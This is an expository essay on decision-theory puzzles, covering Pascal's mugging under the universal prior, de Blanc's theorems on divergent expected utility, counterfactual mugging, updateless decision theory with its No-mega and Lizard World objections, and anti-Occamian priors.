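Solomonoff's universal prior gives Pascal a formula that fixes every probability before anyone makes an offer. Because it penalizes long programs, elaborate stories about the Seventh Dimension start out very improbable, but not improbable enough to offset the enormous payoffs a mugger can promise. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued that anyone who can imagine a number like 3↑↑↑↑3 can also imagine a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky replied that we have to calculate the probability and can't set it to whatever we like. Under the universal prior, it comes out nowhere near that small.

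Suppose that the mugger's story takes s bits and the promised number N takes another d bits. The claim then has weight 2^(−s−d), and the promise contributes

N × 2^(−s−d)

to the expected utility of paying. If the mugger reads out a long string of random digits, each digit adds about 3.3 bits. It makes N ten times larger and the claim ten times less probable, so the product stays roughly the same. Against a mugger who has to spell out his numbers, the prior does its job.

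Most enormous numbers have no description shorter than their digits, but the mugger needs only one with a shorter description, and "3↑↑↑↑3" is six characters long. Turing machines let us count the bits in a description exactly. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while switching between a fixed number of internal states. Some of these machines run forever, but among the n-state machines that start on a tape of 0s and eventually stop, the longest-running takes a number of steps called the nth busy beaver number. Quanta Magazine (2025) lists the first five as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, the last of which a team of mostly amateurs settled in 2024.

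The preprint *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) gives lower bounds for the next two and an encoding that takes 10 bits per state for machines of these sizes. A mugger could promise as many happy days as some particular machine takes steps.

| Promised number of days | Bits for the machine | Weight compared with the first claim | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the longest-running 5-state machine | 50 | 1 | 47,176,870 |
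| Steps of the best known 6-state machine | 60 | 1/1,024 | more than 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑10)) |
| Steps of the best known 7-state machine | 70 | 1/1,048,576 | more than 2↑¹¹(2↑¹¹3) |

Here 2↑↑10 is a tower of ten 2s, and ↑¹¹ stands for eleven arrows. The 5-state promise of 47 million days, given a weight of 2^(−50), would be worth only about 0.00000004 of a day, even if the rest of the mugger's story needed no bits. Ten more bits make the claim 1,024 times less probable but turn the promise into a tower of 2s whose height is itself a huge tower. Adding a million bits for the Seventh Dimension wouldn't make the weighted promise small, because a tower of six 2s is already larger than 2^1,000,060.

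The bit counts depend on the programming language, but short programs can output enormous numbers in other languages too. In the lambda calculus, a minimal language built entirely from functions, Tromp gives a 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number. The smallest Turing machine known to do this takes 168 bits. Graham's number is defined in 64 steps, and the first step produces 3↑↑↑↑3, the number of people Yudkowsky's mugger threatened. A mugger could therefore threaten far more people using a number that takes only 49 bits to specify, about the space of six typed characters.

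According to Yudkowsky, the problem arises because the universal prior assigns lower probability to longer programs, but not to programs that use more time or memory. He considered penalizing time and memory use as well, but thought this would also make it more likely that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies.

### De Blanc's theorems

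The argument so far concerns a single extravagant hypothesis. Peter de Blanc, of Temple University's mathematics department, was one of the people who discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. He later proved that the expected utility calculation fails when an agent considers every such hypothesis.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc considers an agent facing an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number, gets a whole number back, and cares about what comes out. It has tried some inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one, k:

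EU(k) = Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

where the sum runs over all the functions f that the environment might be. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives some positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations. He also assumes that these probabilities don't shrink too fast, meaning that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of them. A prior like Solomonoff's meets this condition. Finally, the utility function is unbounded, and a program can find outcomes whose utility, positive or negative, is as large as one likes.

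The proof starts with a function B, similar to the busy beaver function. With all programs listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n outputs when given the input k. No computable function F can stay above B forever. If one did, we could write a program that looks up its own position m in the list and outputs F(m), since a standard theorem guarantees that programs can refer to themselves in this way. Then B(m) would be at least F(m), contradicting the assumption that F stays above B.

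De Blanc then turns each program that produces a number into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has seen so far. For any new input, it runs the program, then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number the program produced. The conversion is mechanical, so a computable function limits how improbable these hypotheses can become, while the utilities grow as fast as B. Since B overtakes every computable function again and again, there are infinitely many hypotheses for which

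probability × |utility| ≥ 1

Each of these changes the running total by at least 1, so the total never converges. The expected utility of k therefore does not exist, and the same is true for every other untried input.

The result resembles the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n rubles if a coin lands heads n times before its first tails. Each possible n adds half a ruble to the expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal pays a million rubles to play and wins four. The game has familiar solutions. Yudkowsky pointed out that no casino has unlimited resources. One can also suppose that utility grows only with the logarithm of the winnings, so that each extra ruble is worth less than the one before.

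Neither limited resources nor the diminishing value of money gets around de Blanc's theorem. The agent gives some probability to every computable environment, including those with unlimited resources. If each extra ruble is worth less to the agent, the hypotheses pay out more rubles, because they search for an output with enough *utility*. De Blanc concludes that, for computable utility functions, expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

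### Why refusing doesn't restore a verdict

The 2007 theorem covers a single input at a time. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends it to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a perception after each action. The agent compares policies, and its utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If a program can identify sequences with arbitrarily high utility from their beginnings, the expected utility of every policy is undefined or infinite. The expectation is undefined or negative infinity if utility is unbounded below in the same way, and undefined if utility is unbounded in both directions.

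The environments in this proof reproduce the agent's past perceptions and then deliver a sequence worth an enormous amount, whatever the agent does. A policy of refusing all muggers therefore fares no better than a policy of paying them. Excluding these environments and comparing policies on the rest does not solve the problem, because the same construction also yields environments that reward only people who hand over their wallets, and others that reward only people who keep them. The difference in expected utility between the two policies then contains infinitely many large terms of both signs, and does not converge either.

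The problem arises even without a mugger, because the troublesome hypotheses are already in the agent's expected utility sum. Experience doesn't remove them or make them less probable, because each of them predicted everything the agent has observed. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* made a similar point informally, saying that we can mug ourselves just by wondering whether something we do will decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

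Pascal's 99 days therefore came from an incomplete calculation, in which he weighed one exotic possibility and left out the rest. Any agent with limited time has to do something like this, so its sums are finite and it gets an answer. But the answer depends on which extreme hypotheses the agent considers, and a mugger can add one just by describing it.

De Blanc lists several assumptions that one could give up. An agent could exclude some computable environments or have a utility function that no program can calculate, but he suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest change. He also doubts the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Bostrom's Pascal would experience his happy days, so the 2009 theorem applies to him fairly directly. But Yudkowsky's victims are outside our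 world and nobody here would see them die, so the theorem does not cover an agent that cares about them. De Blanc leaves open whether the argument extends to such agents.

### The opposite mugger

The outlandish possibilities may cancel each other out. Many people answer Pascal's original wager, that one should believe in God for an infinite reward, by pointing out that there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to Heaven. Similarly, the mugger might kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people because we *did* pay him. One commenter compared the threat to the possibility that typing QWERTYUIOP causes vast suffering in some outer world. Typing it might just as well prevent such suffering, so nobody needs to avoid it.

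Let p be the probability that N people die if we refuse and q the probability that they die if we pay. Paying then has the higher expected utility when

(p − q) × N > c

If p equals q, the left side is zero however large N is, and we should keep the money. If p is greater than q by any amount, some N is large enough to make us pay.

At Bostrom's stakes, accepting the mugger's offer gives Pascal 100 expected days and takes away one, so he should keep his wallet if refusing is at least 99 percent as likely as paying to bring him the same 1,000 quadrillion days. If the mugger multiplies his promise by a million and Pascal still gives it the same probability, the two chances have to agree to within one part in 100 million. For a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 days, they would have to agree to a precision that nobody could write down.

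Hiller and Hasan offer the most developed defence of cancelling. In their version of the story, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine that he refuses the mugger and that one of the mugger's associates then gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of life because he refused. Pascal had overlooked this possibility only because nobody had mentioned it. The stranger claims that every unlikely reward for one choice is matched by an equally probable and equally valuable reward for the other, so Pascal may ignore both.

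The defence doesn't let Pascal ignore small probabilities in general. A car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. The stranger also concedes that if the exotic rewards were unequal overall, perhaps Pascal should pay. But the stranger thinks they are equal, because Pascal has no reason to assign more expected value to one set of rewards than to the other.

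This is a plausible description of a person, whose probabilities for such things are vague at best, but it doesn't help an agent that calculates them. Under the universal prior, "he rewards people who pay" and "he rewards people who refuse" are different programs. Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the two hypotheses must be equally complex, since one is the reverse of the other. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI worked out the probabilities without trying to make them equal. If one program is one bit shorter, its hypothesis starts out twice as probable. Which program is shorter may depend on the choice of reference computer, so a choice that makes little difference to ordinary prediction could decide whether the agent pays the mugger.

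Evidence can also upset the balance. One commenter thought that the mugger's words must be some evidence that he would do what he said, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others replied that a being with such powers might not keep its word as people do, and that the mugger had a strong incentive to lie. Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the demand is evidence against the mugger's powers, because someone who could give out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for the money in a wallet.

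They are probably right that the mugging should make us more sceptical. But this gives no reason to expect the two probabilities to be exactly equal, and in some cases the evidence favours paying. Another commenter imagined a mugger who has made smaller threats before and has always kept his word. As someone replied, the most likely explanation of his new claim is still that he has lost his mind, but his record makes it at least slightly more probable that he will do as he says. With N at 3↑↑↑↑3, a slight difference is enough to give paying the higher expected utility.

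The difference could equally favour refusing, in which case the agent keeps its five dollars. Yudkowsky thought this was the same problem. If an agent refuses because p is smaller than q by one part in a googolplex, then by the same calculation it should give up almost anything else it values to avoid paying.

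## Payoffs for predicted behaviour and the pathological mugging, 2009 to 2020

In counterfactual mugging, the agent can trust everything it is told, whereas nobody has much reason to believe Pascal's mugger. The agent also stands to lose only $100, yet people still disagree about whether it should pay.

Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem on LessWrong in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, whose honesty is beyond doubt, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that the coin came up tails. It asks the agent for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth

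0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit.

Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easier reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't pay now in the hope of winning a later game. There is also no parallel world in which a copy of the agent collects the prize. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would make paying the cheaper option, but this agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

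The argument from riches doesn't support paying, because everyone who gives Omega the $100 ends up $100 poorer than those who refuse. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, one writer used Yudkowsky's argument for taking one box to argue against paying, saying that if rational agents should win, they can simply keep the money.

A commenter on Nesov's post replied by describing the case where the coin lands heads. Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay $100 after tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and before the toss, heads was as likely as tails.

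Another commenter offered a more everyday version. A company prints 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Only two are left, so each is worth $5,000, and the sellers come to your house while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Two people said they would pay Bob back. But Bob, unlike Omega, is a friend who might do you another favour. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him, so the winnings may not depend on your willingness to pay, as they do in Nesov's problem.

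### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a theory on which the agent should pay. It was later called updateless decision theory, or UDT. On most theories, an agent revises its beliefs based on what it has seen and then picks the best act. A UDT agent instead finds the policy that looks best from its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has seen.

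McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as a formula. A policy f assigns an output to every input the agent might receive, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over the ways E that the world might go, and M(f, E) is the agent's estimate of how likely E is if it implements f. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before it receives any input. When an input X arrives, it looks up what that policy does with X, and it never recalculates the sum.

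Dai illustrated the theory with a short program for counterfactual mugging in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing if Omega asks for the money and $10,100 if the toss goes the other way, an average of $5,050. An agent that would refuse has $100 in both cases. The difference between the two averages is $4,950, which matches Nesov's figure.

A UDT agent can still learn from experience, although it never revises its prior. Suppose it gives a 75 percent chance to a world where a sign says that pressing a red button pays $5, and a 25 percent chance to a world where the sign says the same about a green button. If it sees the sign about the green button, it presses green, because its response to that sign makes no difference in the other world. Dai's example was an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy for predicting the draws gives red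 a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' theorem would.

UDT and ordinary updating recommend different actions when the agent's choice in one situation affects what happens in another. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent would do after tails determines what it gets after heads.

(Dai's first version of the theory chose each output separately, which caused trouble. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong reference page, describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it expects to take $10 in the other case, it should take $10 in this one. Choosing a whole policy at once, as in McAllister's formula, gets the agent $20 either way.)

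The main argument for UDT is that its rivals are inconsistent over time. Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay after tails, but both would agree to pay if asked early enough. The evidential decision theorist would agree any time before learning how the coin landed, while the causal one would have to commit before Omega examines it, since a later commitment can't cause a different prediction. Either agent can foresee a refusal that it would now like to prevent, which gives it a reason to change its own decision procedure.

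An agent that doesn't use UDT might also pay if it can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy in Omega's prediction. Paying earns the real agent $10,000 if the one deciding is the copy, and costs $100 if it is the real agent.

The advance calculation is correct, but someone who could never commit beforehand may fairly ask why they should follow it now. Under UDT, that depends on the agent's prior. A commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that a UDT agent whose prior already includes the result of the toss will refuse to pay. If its builders knew that the coin had landed tails, they had no reason to give it a prior that left this out.

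### The Pathological Decision Challenge

Fifteen days after Dai's post, the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh published *Don't be pathologically mugged*. Psy-Kosh did not object to paying Omega, especially if a simple rule that works well elsewhere also recommends it, but worried that winning the next, stranger problem might mean doing worse in ordinary ones.

The post's example is the Pathological Decision Challenge. Omega sets an agent a series of familiar puzzles, such as Newcomb's problem. Without telling the agent, Omega will also pay an enormous bonus for making the wrong choice in every puzzle, unless Omega predicts that the agent would have failed on purpose had it known about the bonus.

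The bonus goes only to an agent that fails the puzzles when it doesn't know about the bonus but would have passed them if it had known. A sensible agent can't qualify, because it passes when it doesn't know and would fail deliberately if it did. An agent that always picks the option it believes is worst would qualify, but it would do terribly at almost everything else.

Lewis's proof is about openly rewarding irrational choices, so Psy-Kosh's Omega gets around it by keeping the offer secret. One commenter objected that this predictor isn't Omega, because the Omega of the thought experiments doesn't deceive people about payoffs, and leaving out a whole category of them is deception. The secrecy would also make the challenge unfair under the later definition of a fair problem, since it leaves the agent with wrong beliefs about the payoffs.

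The same commenter argued that Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging are exaggerated versions of ordinary situations, so a decision procedure that wins in them will also win in the ordinary ones. This seems right about keeping promises to people who can predict your behaviour well. It is less clear what ordinary situation corresponds to counterfactual mugging, in which a person decides whether to pay $100 after losing a bet they never made.

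Someone else suggested that the agent's ignorance causes the problem, not the rule that rewards wrong answers. Psy-Kosh thought this might be enough to deal with the example but couldn't prove it. The example was deliberately crude, but the next variant of counterfactual mugging might contain a similar conflict that nobody notices, and Psy-Kosh knew of no general way to separate the pathological problems from the merely strange ones.

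Another reply was that pathological cases are rare because rational agents' behaviour makes them rare. If people were pathologically mugged all the time, they would adapt, and the mugging would become a normal decision problem. That may be true of many traps, but adapting doesn't help in Psy-Kosh's challenge, because Omega refuses to pay anyone who would fail the puzzles to get the bonus.

When Psy-Kosh's readers asked how often counterfactual mugging itself comes up, one answered that it comes up whenever people buy home insurance. He imagined an insurer demanding $1,000 in a year without a fire because it would have paid out $300,000 if the house had been going to burn down. This arrangement makes the homeowner money on average if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 301.

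Others objected that real insurers collect the premium before anyone knows whether there will be a fire. Somebody who already knew their house was safe wouldn't buy the policy. Nesov similarly argued that a person buying insurance still thinks a fire is possible, while a person who pays Omega disregards something they have learned. The defender replied that people don't regret buying insurance when the year passes without a fire. But not regretting a premium is different from agreeing to pay one afterwards. The comparison shows that the calculation before the toss is ordinary, but not that the agent should still follow it after tails.

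### Keeping an odd habit to odd cases

Suppose a habit, like leaving the umbrella at home, costs $1 in each of 10,000 ordinary situations, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a predictor will pay $1,000,000 to an agent who has it. The habit then costs ten million times its expected payoff. As in the umbrella story, only a prize of more than $10 trillion would justify it.

Now suppose the predictor pays for what the agent does in one strange situation, which the agent can recognise when it arises. The agent can behave oddly there and normally everywhere else. If the odd act costs $1, the agent loses that dollar only in the one-in-a-billion case where it also wins the million, so the policy is worth about a tenth of a cent. The gain is tiny, but it would still be positive if the chance were one in a trillion. The rarity of strange predictors is therefore a good reason to reject the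 costly habit, but not to reject a policy that changes nothing until the predictor turns up.

A disposition to pay Omega seems harmless in this way. If the chance of meeting Omega is ε, the disposition is worth $4,950 × ε, and it doesn't affect how the agent shops or drives. When a commenter asked Nesov about committing to pay, he replied that one commits to paying "in exactly the situation I described", not to giving $100 to anyone who asks for it.

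A looser policy can be expensive. A comment on Psy-Kosh's post describes a trickster who wants other people's money and is good at passing for an honest predictor. An agent that pays everyone who tells Omega's story gains $4,950 on average from each real Omega and loses $100 to each impostor, so it profits only if it meets fewer than 49.5 impostors for every real Omega. No real Omega has ever appeared, so the agent would probably just lose money.

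Sometimes the agent can't confine its odd behaviour. If the predictor pays the million only to agents who choose the worse option in all 10,000 ordinary situations, an agent can't earn it without giving up the $10,000. In the Pathological Decision Challenge, the bonus depends on what the agent does inside the challenge, but the challenge looks exactly like a normal set of puzzles, so to earn the bonus the agent would have to fail such puzzles every time it met them.

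### No-mega

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* described a case in which even the narrow policy of paying Omega is costly. No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega, appears and doesn't ask you to do anything. It has predicted what you would do if Omega asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 if you would refuse and nothing if you would pay.

The commenter then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays Nesov's game. You have to decide beforehand how you would respond to Omega. The two policies are worth

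Pay: $4,950 × (1 − p)

Refuse: $10,000 × p

so paying is better when p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. Another commenter arrived at 9/29, about 0.310, by making the cost of paying one tenth of the prize, where Nesov had made it one hundredth. For a prize R and a cost c, the threshold is (R − c) ÷ (3R − c). However small the cost, this never exceeds one third, because No-mega always pays an agent that would refuse, while Omega pays an agent that would pay only half the time.

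Yudkowsky replied that someone who has never heard of No-mega has no reason to refuse Omega. He would therefore get No-mega's money only if No-mega predicted what he would do after learning about it. In the thought experiment, an agent can read p off the box, but it would otherwise have to get p from its prior.

A LessWrong post of November 2020 argued that UDT might therefore advise against paying. Before the agent hears from anyone, the post supposes, Omega and No-mega are equally likely:

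| Case | Probability | Would pay Omega | Would refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| No-mega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

At these odds, a UDT agent should refuse. UDT evaluates policies from the prior, so No-mega still counts in the calculation even though an agent talking to Omega knows that it hasn't met No-mega. In the two-button case, the agent could ignore the world with the red sign because its choice made no difference there. But its choice when facing Omega does make a difference in No-mega's world, because No-mega's payment depends on that choice.

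The 2020 post adds that by the time the agent knows it is dealing with Omega, it also knows that the coin landed tails. If it may use the first fact, it is hard to see why it shouldn't use the second and keep its $100. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, an earlier LessWrong post, presents the same dilemma. Either the agent updates on meeting Omega and should then update on the coin too, or it updates on neither and pays only if paying was the best policy under its original prior.

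### Should thought experiments exclude No-mega?

Nesov thought that the argument from No-mega proves too much. One could just as well introduce a being that pays $50,000 to people who *would* pay Omega, or one that rewards either betrayal or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The right being can make any answer to any of the standard problems the best one. He concluded that we can learn from these problems only if we leave out beings that the description doesn't mention.

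He compared this with how people treat other theories. When they ask what a causal decision theorist would do in an experiment, they don't include the possibility that a refrigerator will fall from the sky onto the apparatus. He argued that adding a No-mega the problem doesn't mention is just as out of place.

For counterfactual mugging, Nesov therefore has the agent reason from a state of knowledge that includes the rules of the game but not the result of the toss. The agent is never in this state, since it learns the rules and the result together. Nesov granted that the only reason to set aside the toss but keep the rules is that this leaves a solvable problem. UDT in its full form would set aside everything and choose a policy for all eventualities.

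This is a sensible convention for comparing theories. Someone made a similar case in the replies to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, treating thought experiments as tests of particular features of a theory. If No-megas turned out to be more probable than Omegas under the universal prior, we should change the thought experiment rather than our view of UDT.

But the convention doesn't settle what an agent with a broad prior should do. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, a poster reported getting Nesov to admit that he didn't know how he would act if he met Omega in real life. The poster had renamed the rival predictor Upsilon and imagined two cases. In the first, Omega appears, proves that Upsilon doesn't exist, and asks for $100. In the second, Upsilon appears, proves that Omega doesn't exist, and pays only those who would have refused Omega in the first case.

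Nesov answered that the situation would match the thought experiment only if Omega convinced the agent that Upsilon had been much less likely than Omega all along. Showing that Upsilon is absent isn't enough. The poster said this would be very hard to do. No ordinary observation would be sufficient, because something that didn't happen could still have been likely.

### Pairing every predictor with its opposite

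One participant in the 2010 discussion tried to show that the agent can ignore No-mega and all similar beings at once. For any predictor that does one thing if the agent would pay Omega and another if it wouldn't, there is a possible predictor that does the reverse. The participant held that the two are about equally likely under the universal prior, so their effects cancel out. For example, No-mega is cancelled out by a being that gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega.

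Omega also has an opposite, a liar that would introduce itself as Omega, recite Omega's rules, and then reward people who refuse. The problem stipulates that the agent trusts Omega, so the liar is far less probable than Omega and doesn't cancel out Omega's offer. The agent has only that offer left to consider, so it pays.

The original poster objected that if honest predictors are more probable than liars, the same should hold for all the other pairs, some of which also consist of an honest predictor and a liar. The defender proposed redefining a predictor's opposite so that it reverses the predictor's claims as well as its conduct, which keeps both members of a pair honest. But then Omega's opposite truthfully offers to reward people who would refuse *it*, regardless of how they would treat Omega. The poster no longer saw how such pairs were supposed to cancel, and the argument ended there.

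Even without this difficulty, the cancelling has to be fairly exact. Suppose that predictors who pay $10,000 for refusing Omega are together a thousand times as probable as Omega. If their opposites are less probable than they are by more than one part in about 2,000, the remainder outweighs the $4,950 that Omega offers, and the agent should refuse. This requirement is far looser than in Pascal's mugging, but it gets stricter as Omega becomes less probable compared with everything else. The defender also admitted some unease about cases where the symmetry is imperfect and the stakes are high.

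### Is No-mega more complicated than Omega?

In the 2020 post, the author conceded that Omega *seems* more likely than No-mega but had no way to make this precise. A commenter suggested comparing the lengths of their descriptions. No-mega rewards people according to how they would treat Omega, so any program for No-mega's world has to describe Omega's offer as well as No-mega's behaviour. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe Omega and another 1,000 to describe No-mega, Omega's world has a weight of 2^(−1,000) and No-mega's has 2^(−2,000).

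The post's author replied that No-mega needn't simulate the meeting with Omega, because one can often predict what a program will do without running it. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that No-mega still has to reason about Omega somehow, and guessed that this might take 100 extra bits instead of 1,000.

Far fewer would be enough. With Nesov's payoffs, an agent should pay Omega if No-mega has less than 0.495 times Omega's weight. One extra bit gives it exactly half. The agent should then still refuse, by $3,333 to $3,300, but two extra bits settle the matter in favour of paying. (A prior that favours complex hypotheses would reverse the comparison.)

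So if the universal prior is the right one and both predictors offer the same prize, the commenter's reply is convincing. It is less convincing if No-mega can offer more. When No-mega's description is k bits longer than Omega's, it can still make refusing worthwhile by offering a prize of more than

$4,950 × 2^k

With 100 extra bits, this is about 6 × 10^33 dollars. No economy could pay that much, but a short program can specify a much larger sum, as in Pascal's mugging. An agent with unbounded utility would therefore need another reason to ignore No-mega.

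The reply also assumes that the description of a being that rewards people for refusing Omega has to mention Omega. A being that rewards everyone who refuses requests for $100 would have the same effect, and its description might well be shorter than Omega's.

### Lizard World

Abram Demski, who has written extensively about UDT, thought the 2020 post was essentially right. In his view, a UDT agent might do almost anything in a given situation, depending on its prior, which matters much more for UDT than for causal or evidential decision theory. He still thought the usual practice of leaving out beings that a problem doesn't mention was the most useful way to study UDT, as long as people remember they are doing it. He added that the less probable a decision problem is under the prior, the more likely something else in the prior will outweigh it.

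Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) develops the point with an example. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50 percent chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is always to update on what it sees, even on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks it for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, UDT tells the agent to refuse. Although the agent can see that it isn't in Lizard World, UDT still counts the lizards' reward because it depends on what the agent would do on Earth.

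If the prior probability of Lizard World is one in a million, the reward has to be worth about $4.95 billion. An agent that updates would stop considering the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth, but a UDT agent keeps considering them for as long as it exists.

Nesov had replied in 2020 that causal and evidential decision theory depend on their priors too, but that people are more used to writing down a suitable prior for them. Dai made a similar objection to Demski's essay. An agent that updates might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Nothing the agent sees will count against this god, so it will avoid apples all its life. Dai thought that a reasonable prior would make such gods improbable from the start, and might do the same for the lizards.

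Demski accepted that gods of this kind are a problem for everyone, but replied that UDT has the problem of the lizards too. His answer seems right as far as it goes, because both agents are stuck with hypotheses that no evidence can refute, but the UDT agent also keeps responding to other hypotheses even after evidence has refuted them.

Another commenter noted that the lizards make a difference only if they outweigh the "anti-lizards" who reward the opposite behaviour. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the agent would serve imaginary creatures, but he doubted that everything would cancel out. He still expected many cases in which other possibilities would influence the agent more than what it knew about its own situation, unless someone had designed the prior with this problem in mind.

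He also described a version of counterfactual mugging that doesn't involve lizards. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. A UDT agent that pays the first time will keep paying, since each payment has the same expected value under the prior as the first. After 50 years, it will have paid $260,000. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

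One remedy he considers is for the agent to apply UDT from a prior that incorporates more and more of what it has observed, so that it would eventually stop paying for the old coin toss and stop worrying about the lizards. This would sacrifice some of the consistency that made UDT attractive, because an agent that foresaw the change would, judging by its original prior, prefer to prevent it.

Demski hoped that an agent could still refrain from updating on some facts while updating on the rest. A commenter replied that there is no general way to tell which updates are safe, because a predictor could punish any of them.

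## Anti-Occamian priors and what they cost an agent

The best reason for ignoring No-mega was that a longer description makes a being less probable. In 2008, Yudkowsky described possible minds that would disagree. Some think simpler theories are less likely to be right, so he called their priors anti-Occamian. Others think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. He called these anti-Laplacian, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If their priors have never worked, these minds take that as a reason to keep using them.

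Favoring complicated theories is independent of expecting past patterns to reverse, although the joke combines the two. The theory that forty invisible gears push the sun up every day is needlessly complicated, but it still predicts a sunrise tomorrow. The theory that the sun rises every other day is very simple, but it predicts that a day with a sunrise will be followed by a day without one. The two kinds of mind also suffer very different consequences from their mistakes.

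### Favouring complexity up to a point

No agent can favour complex hypotheses without end. Suppose an agent considers infinitely many hypotheses, only one of which can be true, and measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. There are only finitely many programs of each length, at most 2^L with L bits. Now pick any probability ε greater than zero. No more than 1/ε hypotheses can have a probability of ε or higher, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. These hypotheses are finite in number, so there is a greatest length among them, and everything longer has a probability below ε. This holds however small ε is, so

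P(H) → 0 as the length of H → ∞

For example, if a 20-bit hypothesis has a probability of one in a thousand, at most 999 others can match or exceed that probability. If the longest of those takes 5,000 bits, every hypothesis longer than 5,000 bits is less probable than the 20-bit one.

The 2010 LessWrong post *A Proof of Occam's Razor* presented an argument of this kind as a proof of the principle. Another post, *blunt razor*, states the result as a limit on exceptions to the razor. For any given hypothesis, only finitely many others are more complex yet more probable, or simpler yet less probable. A commenter on the 2010 post noted that the proof assumes countable additivity, the axiom that lets us add up the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses. Without it, every hypothesis could have probability zero even though one of them is certainly true.

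Another commenter had a more damaging objection. The proof relies on so few facts about complexity that it works equally well for "flubbity", an invented property. A hypothesis's flubbity is 1,000,000 minus its complexity if its complexity is below 1,000,000, and equals its complexity otherwise. The proof shows that very flubby hypotheses must be improbable. But among the hypotheses anyone is likely to consider, the less flubby ones are more complex, so an agent that favoured low flubbity would do the opposite of what Occam's razor recommends.

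The same exchange took place in the replies to *Against Occam's Razor*. One commenter argued that some weak form of the razor is inevitable because hypotheses can be only so simple but can be arbitrarily complex. Someone answered that only finitely many hypotheses could be written down in the lifetime of the universe, and that a prior over those can be as un-Occamian as one likes.

An anti-Occamian agent has to count each hypothesis once and judge its complexity by the length of its shortest program. If it instead spread all the probability evenly over programs exactly a million bits long, its prior would still favor simple hypotheses, by Rathmanner and Hutter's counting argument, because many of those programs are short ones with padding.

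### Serving the contrived payer

Suppose an agent knows that one of two payers is watching it. The plain payer gives 1,000,000 units to anyone who always takes an umbrella when it will probably rain. The contrived payer gives the same amount to anyone who does this except on dates that satisfy some elaborate condition, when they must leave it at home. The shortest program for the plain payer's world is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest for the contrived payer's world is 1,100. With weights of 2 to the minus length, the odds in favour of the plain payer are

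2^(−1,000) ÷ 2^(−1,100) = 2^100

to 1, or about 1.3 × 10^30 to 1. The agent always takes its umbrella in the rain, and the contrived payer could change its mind only by offering about 10^30 times as much.

Suppose we now reverse the weights between 1,000 and 1,100 bits, so that a hypothesis of L bits in this range gets 2^(L − 2,100), and rescale all the weights to add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the odds between the two payers, which are now 2^100 to 1 in favour of the contrived one. The agent therefore leaves its umbrella at home on the required dates and gets wet. If the plain payer is the real one, the agent also misses out on the million. The agent has calculated expected utility correctly, and the payoffs are the same as before.

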